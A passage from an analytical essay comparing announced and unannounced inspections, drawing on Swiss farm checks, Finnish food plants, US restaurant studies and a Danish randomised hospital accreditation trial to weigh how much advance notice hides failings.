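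If a farm's last two basic checks found at most minor failings, the canton may replace the next animal protection visit with a desk check of the farm's records, and can continue this way for up to eight years. Both of those basic checks may have been announced, which is the same weakness as in Red Tractor's system. Desk checks do not count towards the quota, so a canton that replaced half of its basic visits with them could still report 20% unannounced. Its farms would then get an unannounced visit once in 40 years on average, as under the old rule.

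With surprise visits this rare, deterrence depends heavily on penalties. In 2017 the authorities cut the subsidies of 16% of recipients by an average of 1,103 francs, for breaches of all kinds. If a farmer gets a surprise visit about every seven years and loses that much each time, the expected loss is about 150 francs a year, which would not buy much extra straw. Serious cases can end in prosecution or a ban on keeping animals, but Bianca Körner of the animal law foundation Tier im Recht told Stöhr that sentences are often too light to deter and that authorities impose bans too rarely.

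Farmers may worry more about the repeat visit. If inspectors find a failing during a subsidy check, they generally have to return in the same calendar year or the next. Veterinary services also make their follow-up visits without notice, according to Stöhr. Reto Wyss, the chief veterinary officer of the canton of Bern, described "regular customers" who improve conditions when he orders them to but let conditions deteriorate again by the next check.

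### Failure rates with and without notice

Each year Switzerland carries out thousands of announced and thousands of unannounced basic checks against the same law. Comparing their failure rates would provide some of the best evidence anywhere on what inspectors miss when farms have notice. BLV publishes only a combined rate, although cantons already report how many checks were unannounced and enter the results in a national database.

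The combined failure rate has risen along with the share of unannounced checks. About 13% of farms had failings at basic checks in 2018, when 35% of the checks were unannounced, and 15.6% did in 2023, when 53% were. If the change in notice explained the whole rise, farms would fail about 8% of announced checks and 22% of unannounced ones. But the rate fell from 16.9% in 2022 to 15.6% in 2023, while the share of unannounced checks rose slightly. That drop is half as large as the increase from 2018 to 2023, so the calculation shows only that a large effect is possible.

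Swiss officials and campaigners believe that notice matters for some failings. Wyss said that inspectors see systematic problems at announced visits too, but that unannounced visits are more likely to reveal failings. Cesare Sciarra of Swiss Animal Protection, a welfare charity, told Gamp that surprise matters much more for animals than for crops, because two days make little difference to a field. Both men gave examples of failings that can be corrected quickly, but neither gave figures.

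A published breakdown of announced and unannounced visits should cover only basic checks, because inspectors also make unannounced visits to farms where they suspect trouble. As with the Swedish records, the breakdown would be most informative if the authorities chose at random which farms to warn.

### A campaign everyone knew about

From 2021 to 2023 the federal and cantonal veterinary authorities ran a nationwide programme of unannounced checks on poultry farms. They told the industry in advance, published guidance on what inspectors would examine, and explained the requirements in the trade press. Each canton was supposed to visit 75% of its larger farms over the three years. Farmers therefore knew that an inspector would probably come and what would be checked, but not on which day.

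Inspectors made 2,149 checks and concentrated on four items. BLV's *Schwerpunktprogramm Geflügel 2021–2023* (2024) gives, for each item, the percentage of checks in which they found a failing.

| Birds | Stocking density | Floors and litter | Air, ventilation and noise | Injuries and care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks up to 10 weeks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Pullets from 11 weeks | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
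| Laying hens and parent birds | 3.8% | 3.7% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Meat chickens | 2.9% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Turkeys | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

These rates are low for visits without notice, particularly for litter. They suggest that few Swiss poultry farms need advance notice to pass on these four points. But the programme had no announced visits for comparison, and the farms had already had time to prepare for the campaign.

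Telling farmers about a campaign has a different effect from telling them the date of a visit. As with Red Tractor's spot checks, farmers could not tidy up for a single morning, but here they also had up to three years to make slow repairs. An egg producer could even end overcrowding by ordering fewer birds for the next flock, which would help those birds for at least as long as the flock lasted. A campaign is weakest after the visit, when the farmer can assume that the inspectors have moved on.

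The results for laying hens partly fit this account. The share of checks that found too many birds fell from 6.6% in 2021 to 3.9% in 2022 and 0.5% in 2023. Failings in the care of injured birds dropped from 5.8% to about 1.5%. Air quality failings did not fall steadily, going from 9.1% to 5.3% and then 7.7%, and on meat chicken farms litter failings rose from 2.2% to 9.2% before falling to 3.4%. Weather and disease affect both air and litter, so farmers have to manage both continually. Inspectors also visited different farms each year, which may explain some of the changes.

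The federal office asked whether the announcement of surprise checks had led farms to take precautions. Of the 19 veterinary offices that answered, 11 said no, six said sometimes and two said mostly. These figures probably understate how much farms prepared, because an inspector who finds dry litter cannot tell whether it was dry before the programme. In answer to another question, seven offices said the programme had raised farmers' awareness and had a preventive effect. The two producers' associations said that advisers had found possible improvements while the authorities were still drafting the programme, and had made them directly with the farmers. More than half of the offices doubted that the programme would change behaviour in the long run.

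Inspectors had little difficulty arriving unannounced. Sixteen offices said it worked well in most cases, three said it was always possible, and one said it was rarely possible. That weakens the cantons' earlier complaint about locked doors, although a large poultry farm is more likely to have someone on site than a part-time farm with a few cows. Körner points out that the veterinary authorities have a legal right to enter and may inspect when the keeper is away. However, disputes over which rooms inspectors may enter are common.

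### Quotas elsewhere

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2021/279 requires organic control bodies to make at least 10% of their inspections each year without prior notice. GLOBALG.A.P. also uses 10%, for its short-notice audits. Both figures apply to checks that normally take place every year, so a farm can expect one such visit in ten years. Although the Swiss legal minimum is higher, at 20%, it produces only half as many such visits because basic checks are four years apart.

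Another approach is to make unannounced visits the default and require inspectors to justify any warning. According to Meidert & Kollegen's *Leitfaden Verhalten bei Kontrollen*, a German law firm's guide for farmers, official inspectors in Germany may announce some farm checks up to 14 days ahead, but should in principle make animal protection checks without notice. For those checks, they can give 48 hours' notice if they need the farmer's help, and longer in rare cases with good reason. A quota has the advantage of producing a number that outsiders can check. A default could lead to far more unannounced visits than a quota, or to far fewer if inspectors nearly always find that they need the farmer's help.

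The Swiss poultry associations said that professional producers are used to unannounced checks by their integrators, the companies that organise production and contract farmers to raise the birds. They said that such visits still cause stress, but that clear information about the requirements had reduced it. The associations rated farmers' acceptance of the state's unannounced checks as mostly or generally high. The veterinary offices were slightly less positive, with 13 of 20 reporting high acceptance.

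### One visit a year

Swiss farmers object more to the number of visits than to their being unannounced. *Faktenblatt Kontrollen und Situation im Bereich Tierschutz* (2019), by the farmers' union Schweizer Bauernverband, describes a dense network of checks. About 97% of farms belong to private labels or market programmes, which also check compliance with animal protection law, sometimes more often than the state does. Inspectors who come for another purpose must report any obvious and serious breach they notice. The union supported more risk-based and unannounced checks and called serious or repeated breaches unacceptable.

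It also argued that the system already finds and punishes failings, since 87% of farms had passed their basic checks in 2018. That figure is not enough to support the argument, because inspectors had given notice of about two-thirds of those checks. The complaint about duplication is stronger, because a farmer who keeps cows, grows crops and sells under two labels may have to show similar records to several inspectors in one year, with little benefit to the animals.

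The government has long accepted this complaint. An ordinance of 2007 already limited public inspections of farms without failings to one a year, or exceptionally two, according to a text on its successor, the *Verordnung über die Koordination der Kontrollen auf Landwirtschaftsbetrieben*. In September 2025 the economics ministry (WBF) went further with its *Aktionsplan Kontrollen auf Landwirtschaftsbetrieben*, which contains about 60 measures agreed with the cantons, farmers' organisations, private labels and retailers. The plan aims for at most one routine check per farm per year, public and private checks combined. Risk-based checks do not count towards this limit, so inspectors can still follow up a tip-off without notice. RSPCA Assured, by contrast, plans to visit some members up to four times.

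The plan keeps the quotas for unannounced visits but could reduce the number of visits they apply to. From 2026, cantons may skip the basic subsidy check each year on up to 10% of their farms if they consider the risk of failings low. As worded, the 10% refers to all farms in the canton, not only those due for a visit. A canton that visits a quarter of its farms each year, the legal minimum for subsidy checks, could therefore drop up to two-fifths of its visits if every exempted farm was due that year. The veterinary office also wants cantons to use more desk checks. Among the private labels, Mutterkuh Schweiz, which represents keepers of suckler cows, will extend the interval between visits to up to four years for farms without failings.

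Combining checks may also make unannounced visits harder, because an inspector who covers animal protection, subsidies and a private label in one visit needs more records and more of the farmer's time. The plan could ease this problem by having label organisations and authorities exchange results through an online platform, with the farmer's consent.

In April 2026 the animal rights group Tier im Fokus sent a protest letter to Guy Parmelin, the minister responsible, demanding more frequent checks, all unannounced. The group complained that the "agricultural lobby" had shaped the plan without any animal protection or environmental organisations, as reported in Schweizer Bauer's *Sie wollen strengere Tierschutzkontrollen* (2026). The plan's list of participants supports this complaint. Apart from public authorities, it includes only farming bodies, labels, an inspection coordinator and retailers.

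Tier im Fokus also commissioned a poll in which 90% of respondents supported consistently unannounced animal protection checks. This does not necessarily mean they wanted more checks. If cantons kept the four-year interval but made every basic check unannounced, each farm would be inspected without notice every four years, nearly twice as often as in 2023, with no extra inspections.

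## Finnish food plants: more failures found when inspectors came unannounced

Switzerland could compare announced and unannounced farm inspections but publishes only their combined failure rate. In Finland, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared routine inspections with and without notice at plants that process meat, fish and milk. Food plants are not farms, but inspectors checked all of them against one rulebook and graded them on one scale, an advantage that the Swedish comparison between Arla and the county lacked.

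There appears to be no comparison of similar size for farms. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms* (Väärikkälä, Hänninen and Nevas, 2019) reports that animal welfare inspections found failings on 24% of cattle farms and 28% of pig farms. The study compared farms by herd size, type of production, region and season, but not by whether the farmer had notice of the inspection.

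### Grades with and without notice

Kosola and colleagues obtained the records of 5,550 inspections at 757 plants from 2016 to 2019. They left out large slaughterhouses, which inspectors monitor continuously. The Finnish rulebook has 97 items, of which an inspector checks only some at each visit. Each item gets one of four grades:

- A: the plant complies.
- B: minor faults that neither make food less safe nor mislead consumers.
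- C: faults that do one or the other, which the plant must correct.
- D: serious faults, or earlier ones that the plant has failed to correct.

The worst grade on any item becomes the grade for the whole visit, and a C or D leads to a follow-up inspection. The table counts C and D grades as failures and covers only routine visits.

| Type of plant | Announced visits | Share that failed | Unannounced visits | Share that failed |
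|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1,147 | 8.9% | 403 | 20.1% |
| Fish | 1,003 | 6.5% | 295 | 15.3% |
| Dairy | 670 | 2.7% | 91 | 5.5% |
| Mixed | 109 | 10.1% | 39 | 12.8% |
| All | 2,929 | 6.7% | 828 | 16.4% |

Kosola and colleagues report that failures were 2.4 times as common at unannounced visits (16.4 divided by 6.7). The records did not show whether another 247 routine visits were announced, but counting them all as announced, or all as unannounced, would barely change the result.

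The overall ratio slightly exaggerates the difference, because meat plants, which fail most often, made up a larger share of the surprise visits than of the announced ones, and dairies made up a smaller share. If the surprise visits had covered the same mix of plants as the announced ones, about 14.9% would have failed, 2.2 times the announced rate.

Unannounced visits made little difference at dairies. Inspectors gave an A at 68% of unannounced visits and 66% of announced ones. The failure rate doubled to 5.5% when visits were unannounced, but that was only five failures in 91 visits, compared with an expected two or three at the announced rate. Dairies may have had fewer problems to hide. Kosola and colleagues note that more dairy operators than fish or small meat operators recognise the risks in their own production.

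### Which failings notice hid

If advance notice gives managers time to correct failings, the gap between announced and unannounced inspections should be widest for failings they can fix quickly. Kosola and colleagues compared the 15 items that inspectors had checked most often. The next table gives the published ratios for ten of them.

| Item | Failed, unannounced | Failed, announced | Ratio | Extra failures per 100 checks |
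|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the inspection report | 1.1% | 0.1% | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Hygiene in food storage | 5.0% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Work clothes | 0.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Staff's working hygiene | 3.4% | 0.5% | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Keeping clean and less clean work apart | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Cleanliness and order of premises | 3.6% | 0.8% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Temperatures in chilled rooms | 2.4% | 0.6% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
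| Maintenance of premises | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Temperatures during production | 3.5% | 1.2% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Sampling and the plant's own tests | 5.3% | 2.4% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The ratios broadly follow how long each failure takes to correct. A manager can pin up a report or hand out clean coats within minutes, but repairing a worn floor requires a builder, and the plant can't go back and do tests it missed months earlier.

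But the largest ratios are based on very few failures. About four plants failed the check on displaying the report at unannounced visits, and one failed it at an announced visit. For work clothes, the numbers were about five and two. The evidence on storage hygiene is much firmer, with about 21 failures in 414 unannounced checks and seven in 1,281 announced ones.

The last column also ranks the problems differently from the ratios. Unannounced visits found more extra failures in maintenance than in work clothes, because maintenance failures are common to begin with. An inspectorate that wanted to know which problems announced visits miss most often would learn more from that column than from the ratios.

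The maintenance results are the hardest to explain by the time plants had to correct faults. Maintenance problems are usually slow to fix, so notice should barely affect them, yet failures were three times as common at unannounced visits. If minor faults are included, 36% of unannounced checks found maintenance problems, against 20% of announced ones. A gap this wide suggests that the plants that got unannounced visits were in worse condition anyway, although some of the faults, such as a loose tile, may have been small enough to repair in a day.

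Sampling fits better. With minor faults included, inspectors found a problem at nearly the same share of unannounced checks (19%) as announced ones (16%). Plants were also slow to correct sampling problems. Those that had failed on sampling had still not fixed the problem at 49% of follow-up inspections, even though they knew an inspector would return.

In the same records, over 30% of plants that failed on displaying the report had still not corrected this by the follow-up. Some managers evidently do not bother to fix even failings that are quick to correct.

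Kosola and colleagues were surprised by the gaps in production temperatures and in keeping clean and less clean work apart, which they did not consider easy to correct. They suggest that some operators knowingly ignore these faults to save money, while others do not fully understand the danger. The gap in keeping work apart has a simpler explanation, which is that workers who normally carry raw and cooked food through the same room can stop doing so for one morning when they expect an inspector.

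### Whether inspectors surprised the worse plants

EU law requires inspections to be unannounced unless notice is necessary to carry them out. Finnish inspectors nevertheless gave notice of 78% of routine visits to food plants, and they may have reserved unannounced visits for plants they distrusted.

The researchers removed the most obvious source of this bias, follow-ups to failed inspections, which would have filled the unannounced group with plants that had known problems. They counted a visit as routine only if the authorities had planned it in advance, the plant had received an A or B at its last inspection, and at least 14 days had passed since then.

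The comparison still included both plants with a previous A and plants with a previous B. At the first routine visit in the study period, 5.3% of plants with an A failed, compared with 16.8% of those with a B. These figures are very close to the failure rates for announced and unannounced visits, so previous grades alone could explain the whole gap, but only if inspectors gave notice to almost every plant with an A and almost none with a B. A weaker tendency to do this would explain much less. If 40% of announced visits and 60% of unannounced visits went to plants with a B, the expected failure rates would be 9.9% and 12.2%, a difference of less than a quarter of the gap that Kosola and colleagues found.

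Inspectors know more about a plant than its last grade, though, and the comparison does not adjust for complaints, a change of manager or an evasive answer on the phone. Inspectors also chose which items to check: they covered staff hygiene at 60% of unannounced visits and 49% of announced ones, and sampling at 23% of unannounced visits and 37% of announced ones. Their choice of items affects the overall grades but not the comparison of single items.

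Kosola and colleagues did not test the gap statistically, because many plants appear in the data several times and a few bad ones could account for many of the failures. They considered the differences large enough to draw conclusions from the raw figures. It is reasonable to conclude from those figures that a gap exists, but not to estimate its exact size.

Finnish restaurants offer a useful check because inspectors there usually came without notice. Kaskela, Sund and Lundén (2020), in *Efficacy of disclosed food safety inspections in restaurants*, compared the first routine inspection of each of 8,139 restaurants in 2017 and 2018. Of these inspections, 76% were unannounced. Inspectors gave a C or D at 22.3% of the unannounced visits and 9.8% of the announced ones, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of 2.3. Because three-quarters of the restaurants got a surprise visit, that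 group cannot consist mainly of places that inspectors distrust. Inspectors could still have given notice mostly to restaurants they trusted, so the announced group may be biased instead.

The restaurant study also suggests another possible explanation. A manager who knows the date is more likely to be there, and can explain things that a junior cook cannot. Kaskela and colleagues found some of the clearest differences in staff training and in what staff tell customers, as well as in work clothes and display of the inspection report. Some failings may therefore have been recorded at surprise visits only because staff could not explain what they did, which would make the kitchen look worse than it was.

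### The same restaurants with and without warning

Comparing each business with itself avoids much of the selection problem. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) makes this comparison in Las Vegas, where one inspector often checks several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall. The first restaurant has almost no warning. The others can hear that an inspector is in the building, and they wait an average of 84 minutes to be inspected. The order varies from visit to visit, so most of these restaurants are inspected first on some occasions and later on others.

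The data covered 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants from 2014 to early 2020. In the raw figures, restaurants inspected first received 46% more penalty points than those inspected later. When Makofske compared each restaurant with its own results on other days and allowed for the inspector, date and hour, the difference fell to 21%. Factors other than warning therefore accounted for more than half of the raw gap. Similar adjustments could also shrink the Finnish ratio, though not necessarily by as much.

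The remaining 21% is good evidence that warning itself matters. Restaurants had 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness, when they were inspected first. Failures to follow procedures, such as washing hands, were 26% more common, but violations that nobody could repair in a few hours, such as faulty plumbing or pests, were only 5% more common. We would expect this pattern if warned restaurants used the time to fix what they could, and it is much clearer here than in the Finnish data. The result also held when Makofske controlled for the restaurant's previous score and inspector fatigue during a shift.

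An earlier study of Los Angeles restaurants, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), found smaller effects. Inspectors recorded 7.75% more violations at surprise inspections, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The records gave only the date of each inspection, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant in a building was inspected first. That probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

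The Las Vegas result is awkward for farm schemes, whose assessors may wait up to an hour at the gate. Kosola and colleagues cite a study by Nwako that found one day's notice affected restaurants' grades, while one hour gave managers time to organise themselves but not to correct failings. The two results are compatible if managers correct failings in the second hour, or if an effect of a fifth is hard to detect without thousands of inspections. Kosola and colleagues recommend that inspectors who must give notice give it as close to the visit as possible.

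### What happens after a run of announced visits

During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona replaced on-site inspections with video calls for kitchens that served vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. The calls had to be scheduled, so the kitchens always knew the date. Most other food businesses continued to get conventional visits, and *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) used them for comparison.

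Inspectors see less on a screen, so Makofske tracked five violations that they detect with tests whether they inspect by video or in person. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these violations by video, and the drop disappeared once they returned in person. At the first on-site visits after the video period, they found 28% more violations of all kinds than before it began.

That increase is some of the best evidence available on deterrence. If scheduled inspections only hid failings, the count should have returned to its old level. It rose above that level, which suggests that the kitchens had let standards slip while there were no surprise visits. Advance notice may not have been the only cause, because inspections by video call also made some failings harder to see.

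### How announced visits can help

Minneapolis used announced visits to teach restaurant managers about food safety. From June 2002, inspectors began each one with a long interview about the hazards in that kitchen, then walked round it, and returned later without notice. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) compared 343 unannounced inspections before such a visit with 157 after one.

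Citations for managers who did not know how to prevent foodborne disease fell from 43% of inspections to 30%, and citations for letting raw food contaminate other food fell from 20% to 9%. Neither rate changed significantly at restaurants that had no announced visit. Inspectors measured these results at surprise visits, so managers could not have produced them by tidying up for a known date.

The other five critical items showed no significant improvement, and citations for dirty food-contact surfaces rose from 32% to 40%, though that could be due to chance. Inspectors had some choice over which restaurants to visit first, and those they chose had more failings of several kinds beforehand, so some might have improved anyway. The interview probably mattered more than the advance notice, since an inspector could hold the same conversation after arriving unannounced if the manager was there.

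Health officials in Salt Lake County tested announced visits more rigorously in 2010. They randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and kept 59 on the usual surprise visits, according to *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011). As Kaskela and colleagues summarise the results, announced inspections were linked to fewer failings only in personal hygiene and clean equipment. Both are easy to put right for a day, so the difference could reflect temporary preparation for the inspection as much as learning.

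In Finland, announced inspections had little lasting benefit. Kaskela and colleagues found that, among restaurants that later had an unannounced inspection, those given notice of the first one had corrected their failings significantly better than the others on only one item. Restaurants that earned an A on an item at an unannounced inspection also had 1.74 times the odds of keeping it at the next inspection, compared with those that earned it at an announced one. This adds to the doubts about Red Tractor's use of announced audits to select farms for spot checks.

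Kaskela and colleagues suggest following announced visits with unannounced ones within a few months at randomly chosen restaurants. Managers would still get the inspector's advice, and would have a reason to keep following it after the visit.

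## Danish hospitals: a randomised trial that found no difference

Finnish inspectors chose which food plants to warn, and their choices may explain part of the gap they recorded. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 23 public hospitals to visits with or without notice. The trial found no significant difference in failings. Salt Lake County had randomised restaurants in the same way, but the Danish trial covered most of a country's public hospitals and also randomised the dates and the inspection teams. It has the strongest design of any study on the question and provides the strongest evidence against the belief that surprise visits reveal much more.

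### How the researchers produced surprise

Hospital accreditation resembles farm assurance in that an outside body checks a hospital against written standards and publishes the result. The Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare inspected hospitals every three years, with a smaller visit in between, and always announced its visits in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for visits took time away from patients, so the institute paid for a trial to help it decide whether to switch to unannounced visits.

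The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals. Seven declined, probably because their next full accreditation visit came straight after the trial. The 23 that took part were 15 general, five psychiatric and three university hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced visits, with some balancing by hospital type and region. Nine surveyors, as hospital accreditors call their assessors, worked in pairs of one doctor and one nurse. All nine made both kinds of visit, and none worked in their home region.

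*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers kept the unannounced visits secret. All 23 hospitals received a date for a meeting with their managers. This meeting normally follows two days of checks on the wards, so the hospitals expected the surveyors two days before it. At 11 hospitals the surveyors came when expected, after contacting the hospital a week ahead to arrange guides. At the other 12 they arrived about three months early. The researchers had considered giving two days' notice, but feared that hospitals would warn each other.

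When surveyors arrived early, a hospital could not make its last-minute preparations. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists some that hospitals use, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty and planning the timetable so that surveyors miss the weak areas. But the 12 hospitals still knew that a visit was coming, and any that had started preparing more than three months ahead would have looked better than on an ordinary day.

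The surveyors used 113 of the accreditation programme's 473 indicators. Of these, 102 concerned whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines in practice, and only four concerned whether the guidelines existed. The surveyors applied all 113 in each department they chose, which produced 16,202 usable measurements, or about 700 per hospital.

### A difference of 0.6 percentage points

Surveyors recorded less than full compliance in 4.0% of measurements at unannounced visits (340 of 8,519) and 3.5% at announced ones (271 of 7,683). After the researchers adjusted for differences between indicators, the gap was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.51 to 1.31).

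Surprise visits found slightly more failings, by 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. The paper reports the difference as −0.6, but its abstract and results section describe that figure differently. The results section calls it the difference in compliance, which the counts confirm. The abstract calls it the difference in the risk of observing non-compliance, which would mean that surprise visits found fewer failings.

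This rules out the rise from 5% to 10% that the researchers had expected, and also a doubling, which would have added 3.5 points. But the upper end of the interval, about 6%, would still mean 70% more failings than at announced visits. The estimate is an increase of about a sixth, close to the 21% that Makofske measured in Las Vegas restaurants. A trial of 23 hospitals could not distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

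Most indicators had four grades, and the gap was widest for the worst one.

| Grade | Unannounced visits | Announced visits |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent implementation | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| Consistent, with a few deviations | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Weak implementation | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Failure of implementation | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Outright failures were about 40% more common at unannounced visits (103 against 65, out of slightly more measurements). The researchers did not test this difference, and one badly run hospital could have produced it. They separately analysed the standards most important to patient safety, such as identifying patients correctly and giving the right medicines, and again found slightly more failings at unannounced visits but no significant difference.

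### Why 16,202 measurements are worth far fewer

Departments in one hospital share managers, training and habits. If surveyors find that three wards check patients' identity properly, the fourth probably does too, so surveying it adds little information. Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation between 0, where measurements from the same hospital are no more alike than those from different hospitals, and 1, where they are identical. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.01 when they planned the trial, but found 0.11.

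With *m* measurements per hospital and a correlation of *r*, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent measurements divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. At the planned correlation, 16,202 measurements would have been equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. At 0.11, they were equivalent to only about 200. The researchers had calculated a 98% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, but the same calculation with the higher correlation gives about 27%.

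By that formula, the confidence interval should also extend about five points either side of the estimate instead of two. Ehlers and colleagues calculated theirs differently, by repeatedly drawing 23 hospitals at random from the 23 in the trial, allowing repeats, and seeing how much the result varied. The calculation worked in only 78 of 100 attempts. The two figures might be compatible if the researchers measured the correlation on a different scale from the percentages. Otherwise the interval is too narrow, and the trial may not rule out a doubling.

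### Whether the announced hospitals prepared

The researchers' main caveat is that the hospitals given notice may not have prepared. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Some may also have doubted the date or used the visit to test their staff without warning. If so, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals, and its result does not show whether notice makes a difference.

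Farmers have much more at stake than the Danish hospitals did, because a farm that loses its certificate may lose its buyer. Even ordinary hospital accreditation in Denmark carried no financial penalty, although the public could read the results online.

Some evidence suggests that the hospitals did prepare. Politicians took a strong interest in accreditation, and the researchers could not confirm rumours that hospitals had agreed to do nothing. The researchers also do not discuss how the results compare with their forecast. Based on earlier visits, when the results counted, they expected failings in 5% of measurements at announced hospitals, but surveyors found 3.5%. Unless the trial used easier indicators, the hospitals either prepared as usual or did just as well without preparing. The second possibility would also mean that notice makes little difference in Danish hospitals.

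However, compliance was about 96%, which left little for a surprise visit to uncover. The researchers were not surprised that both groups did well, since Denmark monitors its hospitals more closely than most rich countries do, and they note that its threshold for accreditation was fairly low. A farm scheme in which half the members have dirty troughs on an ordinary day might get a very different result.

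An American government website on patient safety summarises Ehlers and colleagues as concluding that unannounced visits are no more likely than announced ones to detect quality concerns, but omits the caveat that the visits had no consequences.

### Clinics, childcare centres and nursing homes

An earlier Australian pilot did find a difference. In *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues (2012) gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices, all volunteers, two days' notice and compared their ratings with those from their last announced visits. Ratings were similar overall, but with short notice more organisations fell below the accreditation threshold, and clinical standards did worse than administrative ones. Clinical care may be harder than paperwork to prepare for inspection in two days, or may slip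 more between visits.

The pilot was small and had no control group. Surveyors checked only 15 of the hospital programme's 45 criteria, and an organisation's care could have worsened since its last visit for reasons unrelated to notice. Hinchcliff, who had worked on the pilot, later reviewed the evidence with Glennie and colleagues for the Australian government's hospital standards body. In *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (2017), they judged the pilot's findings weaker than the Danish ones.

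Their review also describes a 1996 American study by Fiene, who took a random sample of childcare centres and compared unannounced inspections with announced ones from the previous six months. Centres that had done well did well again, while those that had done badly did even worse. The decline is notable because chance alone would tend to make the worst performers improve slightly the second time. The study supports Red Tractor's practice of sending surprise visits to farms with poor results. If many centres with good results had been hiding serious failings, their results should have dropped too.

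*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) is an exploratory study of Dutch nursing homes that inspectors visited first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better idea of the care residents received. The fixed order makes the result hard to interpret. Homes could correct their failings before the second visit, but by then inspectors also knew where to look.

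Routine inspection records are even less useful for this purpose. The Dutch health inspectorate's report *Verbetering van de kwaliteit van de ouderenzorg gaat langzaam* (2014) covers 260 announced and 46 unannounced visits to homes for the elderly. Inspectors interviewed staff at nearly every level and read files at the announced visits, but mainly looked around at the unannounced ones. They also used different checklists and scoring for the two, and the inspectorate warned against comparing the results directly. Crowe's comparison of surprise visits with ordinary RSPCA Assured audits, which also found no difference, has a milder form of this problem.

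The inspectorate also tried sending "mystery guests" into elderly care to get a clearer view of daily life. According to *The use of mystery guests by the Dutch Health Inspectorate* (2015), inspectors did not use the guests' reports, because the guests judged and described quality in ways that did not fit the inspectors' methods. Farm schemes could have the same difficulty with covert footage if only what an assessor has seen counts as evidence under their procedures.

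American hospitals provide some evidence that staff behave differently once a surprise visit has begun. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, visits unannounced. Barnett and others compared about 245,000 admissions during its visits to 1,984 hospitals with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Hinchcliff and colleagues report that patients admitted during the visits were slightly but significantly less likely to die within 30 days. The most likely reason is that staff took more care while surveyors were there. The same effect in the Danish trial would have improved results at both announced and unannounced visits.

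### Australia switches without an answer

Hinchcliff and colleagues considered the evidence too thin for firm conclusions and recommended using short-notice visits alongside announced ones. Australia went further, and since July 2023 its hospitals have had only short-notice visits, apart from some first assessments, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2024). Most hospitals get 24 hours' notice, defined as one full business day before the visit starts. They can ask to rule out up to 20 business days in each three-year cycle, and have 60 business days to correct failings.

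The change could have allowed a large before-and-after comparison, but the commission's *Assessment outcomes data for hospitals* combines the results from both systems. It covers 2,956 assessments from January 2019 to February 2026. Splitting the figures at July 2023 would be easy, although the pandemic and the earlier voluntary short-notice visits would complicate the comparison.

Scanlan and colleagues are studying two hospitals in Queensland before and after their first short-notice visit. They will compare safety figures from the 12 months before the visit with those from the six months after it, and will also survey and interview staff. The study may show how the visit affects daily work, but it has no comparison group of hospitals that still get long notice, so the researchers cannot separate the visit's effect from other changes.

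### Why the Danish and Finnish results differ

The Finnish gap of nearly ten percentage points can't be compared directly with Denmark's 0.6, because the Finnish figure counts whole visits, which a plant can fail on a single item, while the Danish one counts individual measurements.

The Danish and Finnish results are closer when compared item by item. Across the 15 items that Kosola and colleagues compared, unannounced visits found between 0.8 and 4.4 more failures per 100 checks than announced visits did. Ten of those differences are below 2.5 points, the largest difference within the Danish interval. The results still disagree somewhat, because the Danish figures also count minor deviations. When the Finnish figures include minor faults too, 30% of unannounced checks found a problem with cleanliness and order, compared with 13% of announced ones.

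The choice of items probably explains part of the remaining difference. Several of the Finnish items, such as storage hygiene, were quick to put right. Danish surveyors mostly checked habits, such as how quickly staff respond to test results, and improving these for two days would mean changing the behaviour of hundreds of people. Finnish dairies, which had few failings, also showed little difference between announced and unannounced visits.

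The stakes also differed. Finnish grades had consequences, so managers had good reason to prepare when they were given notice. The plants inspected without notice may also have been worse to begin with.

These explanations can all be partly true. Suppose that notice hides about a sixth of failings, and more where failings are quick to correct and being caught has serious consequences. Danish researchers would then find a small, non-significant difference, and Finnish researchers would find a larger one, widened further by selection. The Las Vegas gap fits this account, since it shrank but did not disappear when Makofske compared each restaurant with itself.

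### What a farm trial would need

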